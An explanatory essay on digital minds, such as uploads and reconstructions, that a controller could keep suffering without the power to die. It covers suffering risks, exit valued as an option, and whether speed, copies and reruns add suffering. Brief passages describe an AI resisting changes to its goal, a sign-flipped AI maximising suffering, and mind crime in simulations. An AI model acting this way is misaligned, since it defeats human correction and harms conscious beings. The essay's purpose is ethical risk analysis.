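# Digital minds that cannot die under a hostile or misaligned controller

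## The scenario and the terms it uses

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and, if it is conscious, can fare well or badly. Some digital minds might be derived from particular human beings, a prospect welcomed by people who hope to outlive their bodies. But whoever runs the computer could keep a person's mind running in misery, with no way to die. People often conflate three separate questions about this scenario: how bad it would be, how likely it is, and whether human minds or other digital minds would bear most of the suffering.

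An *upload*, or whole brain emulation, is a digital mind made by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it. A *reconstruction* is made to resemble a particular person using records or partial remains, because no intact brain is available. Uploads, reconstructions, revived people and copies of any of these are *human-derived minds*. A *novel digital mind* is not modeled on any particular human. The *controller* is whoever or whatever decides whether a digital mind runs, at what speed, in how many copies and under what conditions. It could be a person, a company, a government or an AI system. *Exit* is a mind's power to end its own existence permanently. Halting a digital mind's program is not enough if the controller has a saved state and can start it again.

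### A chain of five conditions

For a human mind to end up in this position, five things have to happen:

1. Someone or something captures a human mind by scanning a brain, or rebuilds one from what a person left behind.
2. The result is conscious, so that it can suffer.
3. A controller gains power over the mind and holds that power for a long time.
4. The controller causes severe suffering or permits it.
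5. The controller denies the mind exit.

If any condition fails, the scenario fails with it. Its probability is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold (the upright bar reads "given"):

P(scenario) = P(capture) × P(consciousness | capture) × P(lasting power | capture and consciousness) × P(suffering | the three before) × P(no exit | the four before)

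Multiplying five probabilities of one in two gives about 3 per cent, while multiplying five of one in ten gives one in 100,000. Two people who differ by this much on each step will therefore differ by a factor of more than 3,000 on the whole scenario. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

Multiplying average figures can also mislead, because the factors depend on one another. Denial of exit might be rare across all possible controllers but nearly certain from a controller that aims to cause suffering. It makes more sense to calculate the product for each kind of controller separately and then add the results.

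*S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), a talk on risks of extreme suffering, illustrates the scenario with an episode of the British series *Black Mirror*. An upload named Greta refuses to serve as the virtual butler of a smart home, so her operator, Matt, speeds up her time. He waits a few seconds while she lives through many months of solitary confinement. Daniel thinks it virtually certain that nothing will happen in precisely this form, but the story shows why the duration of a controller's power should be measured by how long the mind experiences its captivity. A controller who can speed a mind up may need to hold power for very little calendar time.

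Nobody has yet scanned a human brain and run it on a computer. Whether that becomes possible depends on future neuroscience, but whether the resulting emulation would be conscious is a philosophical question. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious, because experience depends on the right computational structure and does not need carbon-based tissue. They put their propositions forward tentatively, and many philosophers would dispute this one. The argument is also stronger for uploads than for reconstructions, because a model built from someone's letters and recordings might talk like that person but lack the brain structure on which the argument rests.

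A private controller may need secrecy more than strength because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, someone could create, imprison, mistreat and copy digital minds invisibly within one computer. When power lasts for centuries, the worry is lock-in. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes "persistent states", conditions of the world that last for a very long time once entered. Advanced AI could bring one about, because a system that pursues a fixed goal has reason to stop anyone from changing that goal and to build successors that share it.

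### Cruel, indifferent and sign-flipped controllers

The controller's motive affects both how much a mind suffers and whether it can leave. A *cruel* controller wants the mind to suffer. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) consider a society that uses advanced technology to keep criminals and other outcasts alive indefinitely for punishment. They also imagine that the makers of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, instruct it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy with no rules about what happens there. Some owners would almost certainly use theirs for cruelty. DiGiovanni adds that many people feel wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or reform requires, and a dictator could act on that feeling without being a sadist. A cruel controller has a direct reason to stop a mind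 from leaving, because the mind's death would end the suffering the controller wants.

An *indifferent* controller causes suffering as a by-product. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that simulates human beings in enough detail to make them conscious, places them in different situations to study psychology or sociology, and then destroys them. Bostrom calls this kind of harm, done to conscious minds inside an AI's own computations, *mind crime*. Arbital's *Mindcrime* stresses that a superintelligence that outwardly kills nobody might still contain trillions of suffering people. Some writers use the term more broadly. Rourke, whose work is discussed in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, applies it to the abuse of any digital mind, including a digitally mapped human brain. The narrower sense distinguishes an AI whose own reasoning contains the victim from a person who mistreats an upload on a private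 machine, and the two cases call for different safeguards.

Indifference gives only weak support to the last link of the chain. In Sotala and Gloor's example, the simulated people die when the AI has finished with them. An indifferent controller might deny exit because a mind is still useful or because nobody thought to build the option. But it has no interest in misery itself, and the captivity would tend to last only as long as the mind was useful.

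A *sign-flipped* controller pursues the opposite of a good goal. Suppose a system ranks possible futures by a function V that captures what people care about. If an error turns V into −V, the system ranks highest the future that people would most want to avoid. Suppose also that V is zero for an empty universe and far below zero for a universe of miserable people. Killing those people would raise V to zero, so a system that maximises −V has a reason to keep them alive and suffering. If V is higher when people are free to leave, the system also has a reason to deny them that freedom.

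A clean reversal is the extreme case of what DiGiovanni calls a "near miss", in which training almost succeeds in giving an AI human values and so makes suffering relevant to its decisions. A near miss can also occur without a reversal. For example, an AI that cares about conscious minds but misunderstands happiness could fill the world with suffering minds while pursuing what its makers called the minds' welfare.

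Extortion fits none of the three types neatly. In a conflict, one party might make minds suffer, or threaten to, to pressure an opponent who cares about them. Like an indifferent controller, the extortionist places no value on the suffering itself and would stop once it was no longer useful. But the threat is more effective when the suffering is worse and the victims have less chance of leaving, so the treatment could look much like cruelty. Matt's case is similar, since he makes Greta suffer only to get her to obey.

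Daniel thinks evil intent is a tiny part of the worry, and DiGiovanni agrees that any given agent is unlikely to aim at causing suffering. Cruel and sign-flipped controllers have the strongest reasons to refuse to let a mind die, but they seem less likely than indifferent ones, many of which would delete a mind once it had served its purpose.

### Suffering risk, and how it differs from extinction

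Most writing on such futures concerns the broader category of *suffering risks*, or s-risks. Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk whose adverse outcome "would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale", meaning an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". They sort the possible outcomes into three types.

In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, some fraction of the population at a given time suffers so severely that the total far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a civilisation of a thousand trillion minds, for example, one in a thousand could live in torment while the rest were happy, and that would still be a trillion minds in torment. A *net suffering outcome* occurs when, at some point in time, people whose lives consist mostly of suffering outnumber people whose lives are mostly happy. This might be temporary, and someone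 who weighs happiness against suffering might accept it if it led to a much larger happy population later. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the miserable outnumber the happy among all the people who will ever live. A future can fit more than one of these definitions.

Sotala and Gloor explain the idea of a net outcome with a deliberately simple scoring: +1 for a predominantly happy life, 0 for never existing and −1 for a predominantly unhappy life. This works badly for minds that cannot die, because an unhappy life scores −1 whether it lasts eighty years or eighty million. The count of lives leaves out duration, which is what makes being unable to die alarming. Both net types are based on such a count. Only the astronomical type accounts for how long a life lasts, because it measures the amount of suffering.

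Captivity without exit and suffering risks (s-risks) overlap, but neither implies the other. Keeping one upload in a basement for a thousand subjective years (years as the mind experiences them) would be horrific, but far short of astronomical in scale. Daniel says explicitly that Greta's story is not an s-risk. Many s-risks also involve no human-derived minds. The victims might be novel digital minds doing an AI's work, or wild animals on planets that a spacefaring civilisation has seeded with life.

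Extinction removes everything good that the future might have held, but it also ends human suffering. On many views of value, the resulting future is worth nothing, whereas a suffering risk can produce a future worth less than nothing. Sotala and Gloor compare these outcomes in a table that rates death as "terminal" in severity and has a further column, "hellish", for fates worse than death. Their example of a hellish fate for an individual is prolonged torture followed by death. Because that torture ends in death, a mind that cannot die is in a worse position than the worst individual case in their table.

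The risks of extinction and of long-lasting suffering call for partly different precautions. Daniel gives a toy example: a guarantee that any superintelligent AI shuts down after 1,000 years would do little to prevent extinction, but it would end suffering that might otherwise last far longer. Disaster shelters do roughly the opposite, since they help humanity survive but don't make its future more likely to be good if it does. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom suggests that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in the fairly unlikely case that it concluded after long deliberation that a quick end was best. He adds that this would help only a civilisation wise enough not to use those means by mistake.

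A suffering risk (s-risk) can also occur without extinction, even in a flourishing civilisation. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. Daniel presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risks but allows an exception. If suffering filled a quarter of the universe and happiness filled the rest, some people would consider humanity's potential fulfilled.

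The literature is divided on how likely s-risks are. Daniel argued that they are not much less probable than extinction through AI, because they require only superintelligent AI and machines that can feel, both of which people who worry about AI already discuss. DiGiovanni judges the worst s-risks to be much less likely than extinction. Daniel's argument does not fully apply to human-derived minds. An AI could build novel digital minds without scanning a brain, so capture is an extra condition that his argument does not account for.

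### Where the idea came from

The vocabulary is recent. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted risks on a grid by how many people they affect and how badly, and his scale of severity ended at "terminal". His 2013 paper added "hellish" in brackets at the far end of the scale, for states much worse than death, but noted that it would not explore the possibility. His book *Superintelligence* introduced mind crime in 2014. From 2016 the Foundational Research Institute, a group within the effective altruism movement that has since become the Center on Long-Term Risk, made such outcomes its main subject. David Althaus and Gloor set out the case for reducing them that year, and Daniel's talk and Sotala and Gloor's paper followed in 2017. In December 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, used the term *hyperexistential risk*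 for any AI outcome worse than the quick death of everyone, and argued that engineers should keep their designs far from any that could produce one. He defined the category by how bad the outcome is, with no minimum number of victims, so in that respect it is closer than "suffering risk" to the case of a single trapped mind.

### The evidence for each link

No one method covers the whole chain, and each kind of evidence has a characteristic weakness.

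| Link | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Laboratory work on preserving, scanning and modelling brains | Success with small brains or tissue samples may not extend to a whole human brain |
| Consciousness | Philosophical argument about what experience depends on, and about whether a copy would be the same person | No accepted test settles whether a machine is conscious |
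| Lasting power | Strategic reasoning about AI and institutions; physical calculation of how fast and how long computers can run | Physics sets upper limits and does not predict what anyone will do |
| Suffering | The record of human cruelty; machine-learning experiments on reversed goals and hostile behaviour | Future controllers may differ greatly from today's people and AI systems |
| No exit | Reasoning about motives; observation of people who find their lives unbearable | Every human case so far has ended in death |

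Surveys and forecasts can cover any of these links, but respondents and forecasters have no record of similar events to learn from. DiGiovanni lists the lack of direct evidence for s-risks as one reason to think they are very improbable.

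## What a life loses when it cannot end

No one has lived an endless life, so philosophers who ask what one would be worth have had to rely on fiction. Many begin with "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay by the British philosopher Bernard Williams named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, has stayed young for some three hundred years by taking an elixir, and nothing interests her any more. Williams concluded that people should refuse immortality even on good terms, because a life that went on long enough would become tedious. Thomas Nagel disagreed, saying that he would always choose to live another week over dying in five minutes.

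Both cases leave the person a way out. Makropulos can stop drinking the elixir, and The Philosophers' Magazine recounts that in the play she does. Someone who shares Nagel's preference could still change their mind next week. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death* (2019) describes an elixir that offers perpetual health and immortality for one's loved ones, but nobody who takes it can reverse it or die by suicide. A person could sensibly accept immortality with a way out and refuse it without one, even if they expected the same life from both, because only the second is a disaster if they turn out to be wrong.

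### How exit puts a floor under a life

On the prevailing view of why death is bad, which *The Option Value of Life* (Burri, 2019) sets out as the Deprivation Account, being dead is neither good nor bad in itself. A person's death is bad for her if she would have lived a better life without it, and good for her if she would have lived a worse one. So if all her remaining years would be bad, she does better to lose them. If she can leave, her life as a whole will be worth at least roughly what it was worth when she found out what lay ahead, minus whatever she suffers before she gets out. A slow exit lowers this minimum, because exit limits how long she suffers but not how intensely.

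The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks the nothingness after death might be bad in itself. Burri rejects this, partly because it would count against having children, since every child dies. But Kamm allows that something like torture can outweigh the badness of nothingness, so on her view death would still limit how bad a life can get, though the limit would be lower.

Story (2022), in *Cryonics*, calls a life a *Trap Situation* when it has permanently stopped being worth living and the person can no longer end it. He thinks people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease are often in one. Their bodies still fail within years, so their situation ends even though they cannot end it themselves. A digital mind might not have even that limit. Theologians have long argued over a similar question, whether the suffering of the damned ever ends. On the traditional Christian model, as the Internet Encyclopedia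 of Philosophy explains, hell involves permanent conscious suffering. Annihilationists believe that the damned eventually cease to exist, which would be a very different fate even if the first thousand years were the same.

### What the option is worth

*A Contingent Claim Analysis of Suicide* compares the power to end one's life to an American put option, which lets the owner of an asset sell it at a fixed price at any time before the option expires. The owner can still get that price if the asset's value falls, and can keep the asset if its value rises. In this comparison, a person who can end their life can give up the rest of it if it would be bad and keep it if it would be good.

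Suppose a 1,000-year life has equal chances of being worth +1 a year or −1 a year to the person living it, and that she learns which after one year. If she can leave, she lives out the good life but only one year of the bad one:

0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (−1) = 499.5

If she can't leave, the two possibilities cancel out:

0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = 0

Making the bad life longer or worse has very different effects in the two cases.

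| The bad life | Expected value with exit | Expected value without exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years at −1 | 499.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 years at −1 | 499.5 | −4,500 |
| 1,000 years at −10 | 495 | −4,500 |
| 10,000 years at −10 | 495 | −49,500 |

If she can exit, a longer bad life is no worse for her, because she never lives the extra years. A more intense one is a little worse, because she still has to live through the first year. If she can't exit, the total harm is the length multiplied by the intensity. The value of exit is p × b × (T − t), where p is the probability of the bad life, b is how bad each year of it is, T is how many years it would last and t is how many pass before she leaves. This value doesn't depend on how good the good life would be.

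If we vary only the probability of the bad life in the last row of the table, the gamble without exit becomes worse than never existing once that probability passes about 1 per cent. With exit after a year, the threshold is about 99 per cent.

Delay also lowers the expected value, which falls from 495 to 0 if the bad life is worth −10 a year and the controller takes a century to grant a request to leave.

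All these sums assume that a good year cancels out a bad one. Some moral views deny this for the worst suffering. Sotala and Gloor describe the intuition that no amount of happiness can counterbalance torture. On that view, a score of 0 for the inescapable life is far too high, and exit is worth more than the formula implies.

Burri uses the idea of an option to explain why a person with a bleak outlook may still have good reason to stay alive. She imagines a patient with a newly diagnosed illness that has a 90 per cent chance of causing years of pain and a 10 per cent chance of staying mild. The patient's whole life would be worth 500 if she died today, 400 if the pain came and 600 if it didn't. Weighting the last two values by their probabilities makes staying alive worth 420, which is less than 500. But if she loses nothing by waiting to see how the illness develops, and can choose to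 die only if the pain comes, staying alive is worth 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 600 = 510. Burri concludes that dying today is most likely not in the patient's interest unless she is already in unbearable pain, so for people living now the argument often favours staying alive.

Her appendix models the same reasoning. In simplified form, waiting brings one unit of suffering, followed by good news worth G with probability q, or otherwise bad news worth −B. If the person can still leave later, waiting is worthwhile when qG is greater than 1. The size of B does not matter, because they would leave rather than live through it. If they cannot leave later, waiting is worthwhile only when qG is greater than 1 + (1 − q)B, and B can grow without limit.

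Relief from suffering, like exit, is a way to deal with a bad future. *The value of planned death* (Chan and Lien, 2010) models euthanasia as an exit option and suggests that more spending on pain management research could reduce demand for it. Relief lowers b, and if b falls to zero, exit saves nothing. A captive digital mind depends on its controller for both relief and exit.

### Threats, bargaining and the expectation of an end

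Exit also limits what a controller can demand. Suppose the rest of a mind's life is worth V to it, and a controller threatens to make that life worse unless it obeys. If the mind can leave at once, it can lose at most V, so it has no reason of its own to give up more than that. Once its life is worth nothing to it, the controller has no threat left. Without exit, the mind's possible loss has no such limit, because the controller can always threaten longer or worse suffering.

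A mind that can end its life may also have something to bargain with. In one of Story's examples, an upload lives in a virtual world owned by a technology company. The inhabitants' activities make money for the company, so it forbids them to end their lives. If they could, the company would have to make life there tolerable or lose its income. They would have this leverage only if the company kept no saved states from which it could restore them. Being able to die also doesn't protect a mind from threats against someone else it cares about.

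A sufferer who knows the pain will never end has no end to count down to, and feels despair on top of the pain. Someone whose life is going well could also live more easily knowing that they could end it if it went wrong, even if they never did. These effects are plausible, but the calculations above don't include them, and their size is a question for psychology.

### Denial of escape as a wrong in itself

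Imagine two minds that suffer equally for ten years and then die. One could have left at any time but chose to stay, while the other asked to leave and the controller refused every request. If we count only suffering, the two cases are equally bad. Many people would still say that the controller had wronged the second mind in a further way. Sotala and Gloor express this idea in terms of rights, writing that enormous suffering could violate a mind's right to meaningful autonomy if the mind had "no meaningful option to escape it". A right to request deletion is hardly a meaningful option if the controller can ignore the request.

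*Beyond Price* (Velleman 2015) distinguishes two senses of autonomy. Respecting autonomy in Kant's sense means acting only for reasons that one could rationally share with everyone affected. In the other sense, autonomy is a good that can be increased by giving people more options. A controller who keeps a mind alive to enjoy its misery violates autonomy in both senses, because the mind could not share that reason and has no option to leave. A mind in a forgotten program lacks autonomy only in the second sense, since nobody decided to keep it there and its captivity doesn't express anyone's contempt for it. Its owner may still be guilty of negligence, which is a different wrong.

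Velleman denies that people have a general moral right to end their lives, but he thinks that respect for a person's dignity can require others to help them die when circumstances are compromising that dignity beyond repair. Permanent torment seems to fit that description, so someone could object to denying a mind escape from it without accepting a general right to die.

Prior consent makes the case harder. The person who drinks the irreversible elixir has agreed to give up the option of dying, and the company's customers might have signed a contract with the same term. If the right to die belongs to the person who signed, they may have waived it. But a promise made thousands of years earlier, when nobody could foresee the conditions, is weak evidence that the person enduring them has consented.

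### Where exit fails or does harm

The power to die helps a mind only if it can judge its prospects and act on that judgement. Velleman thinks the circumstances that justify euthanasia usually impair the patient's ability to decide. A controller with access to a digital mind's program might go further and remove its wish to die but not its suffering. One remedy is to let someone else decide. Burri considers a coma patient who might wake up to a life not worth living. If doctors could end that life later, the family would have more reason to let them try to save the patient now. A guardian could likewise decide for a digital mind, or its program could be set to stop on a certain date, but either safeguard would need protection from the controller.

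People can also leave too early. They often adapt to conditions they had expected to find unbearable, and the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whom Burri quotes, argue that suicides often "project the bleak present into an equally bleak future". The longer captivity would last, the less the case for exit depends on good judgement. In the first example, if the bad life has only a 1 per cent chance and both lives would last 1,000 years, exit does more harm than good when more than about one in 99 people in the good life mistakenly leave after a year. If the bad life would instead last 100,000 years, exit does more good than harm even if everyone in the good life makes that mistake.

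Leaving also gives up the chance of rescue. Suppose someone learns after one year that she is in the bad life, and knows that help may come in year 100 and make the remaining 900 years good. Waiting means 99 more bad years, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of rescue is above 11 per cent. If rescue would bring 90,000 good years, a chance of about one in 900 is enough. A mind that can leave later can choose to wait for rescue on those odds.

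In *Life as a Trust Game*, Ponthiere replies to Burri that the option of ending one's life later can sometimes encourage a person to end it now. He treats a life as a game between a young self and an old self who may disagree. In his example, the young self values dying now at 1 and a good future at 2. The young self values a bad future at 1 if the old self endures it, but at 0.5 if the old self ends it, because the young self sees that as disloyal. The bad future has a 75 per cent chance. If the old self can choose death, staying alive has an expected value of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.875, so the young self chooses to die now. If the old self can't, the expected value is 1.25, so the young self chooses to live.

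The example works because the young self wants the old self to keep living when the old self would rather die. The scores measure the young self's wishes, not the old self's welfare. A young self who expected torture would hardly want the old self to endure it. When both selves agree that dying would be better, Ponthiere's model gives the same answer as Burri's.

Velleman's objection is harder to answer because he assumes that patients never choose wrongly. Building on work by Thomas Schelling and Gerald Dworkin, he argues that an option can harm even someone who uses it well. A night cashier who can open the safe is a target for robbers, and would be better off unable to open it. A patient who is offered euthanasia can no longer stay alive by default. Relatives who bear the cost of the patient's care may expect a reason for refusing, and having to give one may make the patient's life worse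 than it was before the offer. Digital minds could face the same pressure from whoever pays for their hardware.

But the patients Velleman discusses will all die anyway. Withholding the option to die might mean months or years of suffering for them, and for some that might be justified to protect others from pressure. It is much harder to justify when the suffering could last for millennia. Velleman also observes that much of the harm of having the option comes from being seen to have it, so an exit that a mind could use privately, and that nobody offered or advertised, would avoid some of that harm.

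### Why lasting captivity needs a motive

Running a mind takes hardware and energy, so an indifferent controller has a reason to delete a mind that is no longer useful, whether or not that mind asked to be deleted. Sotala and Gloor note that earlier work on superintelligence mostly took the worst case to be extinction, with an indifferent AI killing people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. Such a controller would hold a mind for centuries only if it had some use for the mind or if some process kept the mind running unattended.

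Story's four examples fit this pattern. In the first, researchers keep a revived person alive as a rare specimen of the twenty-first century. In the second, the technology company keeps its uploads because they are profitable. In the third, the law forbids suicide and the authorities can enforce it, so a revived person who cannot adjust to an unfamiliar world has to stay. The last is closest to neglect. Preservation has damaged someone's brain, and advanced medicine keeps her alive for centuries with severe dementia, though nobody wants her to suffer.

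A forgotten digital mind is unlikely to keep running for very long, because machines break down, budgets run out and owners clear old files. If it had a 1 per cent chance of being stopped each calendar year, it would run for about 100 years on average, and only about one in 23,000 such minds would last 1,000 years. The 1 per cent is a guess, and a mind that ran fast could experience many more subjective years in the same time. But a controller with a motive to hold the mind would repair the machine, pay the bills and restore the mind after a failure, so the length of captivity would depend on how long the controller kept both its power and its motive.

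## Whether speed, copies and repetition multiply suffering

A controller that holds a mind for ten calendar years could make it suffer for much longer than ten years by speeding it up, and could run many copies of it at once. The simplest way to estimate the total is to multiply:

total suffering = intensity × speed-up × number of copies × calendar time

A mind's speed-up is the number of subjective years it lives in each calendar year. One mind running at 1,000 times human speed for 10 calendar years lives 10,000 subjective years. A million copies together live 10 billion subjective years, somewhat more than all living humans live in one year. Whether any computer could reach such speeds and numbers depends on physics.

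Philosophers dispute both assumptions behind this formula: that a thousandfold speed-up, a thousand copies and a thousandfold longer captivity are equally bad, and that doubling a pain's intensity is as bad as doubling its length.

### Whether a faster mind suffers more

At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year takes just under nine hours. Most people would say that a mind in pain throughout those nine hours has suffered for a year. Viewers of the *Black Mirror* episode probably judge Greta's confinement the same way.

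Jason Schukraft's *The Subjective Experience of Time* (2020), a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, applies the same idea to animals. Some animals perceive much faster events than people do. For example, a flickering light looks continuous to a human at about 60 flashes a second, but a small bird called the pied flycatcher still sees flicker at rates approaching 146. Schukraft reasons that if such animals live through more subjective moments per second, their pain probably involves more suffering per second too. He put the chance that morally relevant differences of this kind exist at about 70 per cent. But he called the research quite speculative, and found only a handful of studies that directly tested differences in how people experience time and none that tested them in other animals.

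His argument for counting felt time compares duration with intensity. If the same electric shock hurts one person more than another, what matters morally is how much it hurts, not the strength of the current. He sees no reason to treat duration differently. The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen responds in *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*. He agrees that when someone touches a hot stove, what matters is how long the burning sensation lasts, not how long the hand was on the stove, but a clock can measure how long the sensation lasts too.

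Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) sets out the full case against the view that felt time matters to welfare. It first separates what people believe about duration from what they feel. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but always believes it was five is no better off. So if subjective time matters, the experience itself has to differ, and the paper examines two theories of how it might.

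The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips think people sense how fast outside events move compared with their own thoughts. This would explain why time seems to slow down in emergencies. One student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour recalled that the few seconds before the car stopped felt like five minutes. Mogensen finds the theory plausible, but sees no reason for a pain to be worse merely because the sufferer is thinking quickly.

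Carla Merino-Rajme suggests instead that experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it takes up more of them. Mogensen asks why more frames should mean more suffering. A mind whose experience flowed continuously would have no frames to count, yet eight hours of pain would still be worse for it than one second. He considers two possible answers:

- **Peaks.** A mind with more frames might feel brief peaks of pain that a slower mind would average out. This matters if the badness of pain rises faster than its intensity. If badness is the square of intensity, for example, a pain that alternates between 2 and 8 has an average badness of 34, while a steady pain of 5 scores 25. But extra frames would not make a steady pain any worse.
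- **Gaps.** People might be unconscious for an instant between frames. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y, packing the frames more tightly can multiply the pain by at most 1 + y/x. When frames and gaps are equally long, the limit is 2. A factor of 1,000 would be possible only if consciousness filled a thousandth of ordinary waking life. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

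Many people find a different argument for felt time more convincing. Suppose tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth to death. Engineers later simulate her life from the recordings, in under an hour on fast hardware and over decades on slow hardware. Every run contains the same experiences in the same order, and no Simone can tell which run she is in, so they all seem to fare equally well.

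Mogensen replies that whether two runs are indistinguishable depends on which moments we compare. Half an hour in, the fast Simone may be middle-aged while the slow one is a newborn, so the runs differ if we match moments by clock time. They are identical if we match moments by felt time, but that assumes felt time is what counts. Allowing any one-to-one matching makes the test for indistinguishability too easy to pass. He imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain. We can match each moment t of a one-second pain to moment 2t of a two-second pain and find no difference within any pair, yet two seconds of pain is worse than one.

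These replies weaken the case for felt time, but counting by the clock also has strange results. Suppose a controller slows a mind down so much that one second of its pain takes a century to compute. If clock time is what counts, that second is as bad as a century of pain, although the mind has only a second's worth of thoughts and notices nothing unusual. A reader's comment under Mogensen's summary offers a reason to reject this. Lowering a processor's clock speed leaves the signals inside it moving as fast as before and only lengthens the wait between steps. If the waits are like dreamless sleep, the slow run contains no more pain than the fast one. By the same reasoning, a controller who speeds a mind up by cutting out the waits increases its suffering per second of clock time. A speed-up from faster circuits would need a different argument.

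Mogensen puts the chance that animals' rates of experience differ in a morally relevant way at 10 to 30 per cent. He doubts that such differences matter, rather than that they exist. He adds that his view is not very stable, and the figure concerns animals, but it is useful for illustration. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that felt time counts, and that a year at human speed is equally bad on either view. The expected multiplier for a mind at 1,000 times human speed is then:

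0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 = 200.8

So even someone who thinks felt time probably does not matter should divide the estimate by only about five. If they give it a 1 per cent chance of mattering, the multiplier is still about 11.

### Whether identical copies add suffering

If a controller runs two exact copies of a mind in pain and gives them the same inputs, both will go through the same states. Bostrom (2006) asks in *Quantity of experience* whether there are then two pains or one. *Duplication* is the view that there are two, and *Unification* is the view that there is one, with two physical bases. He leaves aside whether the copies are the same person.

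Bostrom defends Duplication by showing what follows if it is false. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone would cause no pain if a brain in exactly the resulting state already existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, chance processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain. Under Duplication, a torturer does cause pain, but an infinite universe still poses problems, since adding one pain to an infinite amount leaves it infinite.

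Unification would also undermine scientific evidence. Measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang give a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will misread it as 3.1. We can trust our reading because correct readings vastly outnumber wrong ones. If identical experiences counted only once, readings of 3.1 would be as common as readings of 2.7, and neither would be evidence of the true temperature.

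Bostrom found only one philosopher who had explicitly argued that identical brains in identical states share a single experience. Arnold Zuboff, in *One Self* (1990), imagines your brain at one end of an operating table and an exact duplicate at the other, both receiving the same stimulation. A scientist exchanges matching quarters of the two brains, one quarter at a time, and you never seem to move. But the result is the same as if he had exchanged the whole brains at once, in which case you would have said that you had moved. Zuboff concludes that there was only ever one experience, occurring in both places. He compares an experience to a novel, since a shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* still has only one novel and one Huck.

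Bostrom answers that there were two identical experiences throughout, one at each end of the table. There were two whether we say that the brains changed places or that they exchanged their matter. Where you end up is a question about personal identity, and someone could accept Zuboff's answer to it without accepting that two identical pains count as one.

Zuboff's larger claim, that all conscious beings are a single subject, has the same gap. He argues that on the ordinary view your existence took almost unbelievable luck, because one particular sperm out of some 200 million had to reach the egg, and every ancestor needed similar luck. On his view you would have existed whoever was born, so no luck was needed. Closer To Truth's *Zuboff’s Universalism* raises the objection that only people who do exist can ask the question. Zuboff replies with the case of a guest who wakes in a hotel full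 of drugged sleepers. The guest can reasonably infer that the organisers woke everyone, rather than only the winner of a nearly impossible lottery, even though a guest still asleep could infer nothing. But even if this argument succeeds, it shows only that one subject has all the experiences, and that subject could still feel the same pain twice.

Unification would reduce total suffering only for exact copies. A million copies that receive different inputs will soon have a million different experiences, and both views count all of them. Zuboff thinks the one subject should have equal concern for all sentient beings, so a controller could not use his view to excuse mistreating a varied population.

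The choice of views makes an enormous difference to the opening example of a million copies running for 10 years at 1,000 times human speed:

| What counts as duration | Every exact copy counts | Exact copies count once |
|---|---|---|
| Felt time | 10 billion years of suffering | 10,000 years |
| Clock time | 10 million years | 10 years |

The views also differ on how a controller could do the most harm with limited hardware. Suppose it can run either one mind at 1,000 times human speed or 1,000 minds at human speed. If felt time and every copy count, the two are equally bad. If clock time counts instead of felt time, running 1,000 minds is 1,000 times worse.

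### When one mind becomes two

If copies do add suffering, a controller's hardware might hold more minds than its owner realises. Bostrom imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. Someone draws an imaginary line down the middle of every wire and component, slides a thin insulating sheet in along the line, and then pulls the two halves apart. Drawing the line changes nothing, and separating two circuits that already work independently changes nothing important. So the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond independently to different inputs.

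If an engineer doubled every logic gate, the basic component of a computer, and rejoined the outputs immediately, there would still be only one mind, because a single gate is too simple to support an experience. If larger sections ran separately for long enough, parts of the experience would occur twice. By this reasoning, three separate computers running the same mind in pain would hold three minds in pain, even if the owner thought of two of them as backups.

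Bostrom considers a computer with unreliable parts that happens, by luck, to carry out a program correctly. The experience surely occurs if the parts are only slightly unreliable, and surely does not if they behave purely at random. He finds it implausible that experience disappears at a sharp point between these extremes, and suggests that a machine between them might produce a fraction of a mind, say 0.85. The pain would feel exactly the same, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person suffers than when two do. He also mentions the alternative that there is no fact about whether the program has run. Ordinary computers are so reliable that these fractions would probably make little difference to total suffering.

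### Running the same mind again

A controller could also save a mind's state, put it through a day of pain, then restore the saved state and repeat the same day, for 1,000 runs in all. The mind would not remember the earlier runs. Bostrom's arguments for Duplication apply here. He finds it very odd that a brain might feel nothing because another brain went through the same states millions of years ago. On his view, the 1,000 runs contain 1,000 days of suffering. Zuboff counts identical experiences as a single experience, whenever they occur, so on his view exact repeats add no suffering to that of the first day.

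An example from Mogensen suggests that pain matters no less if the sufferer forgets it. One minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes is not as bad as six real minutes. If false memories don't add to what someone has suffered, forgetting shouldn't reduce it.

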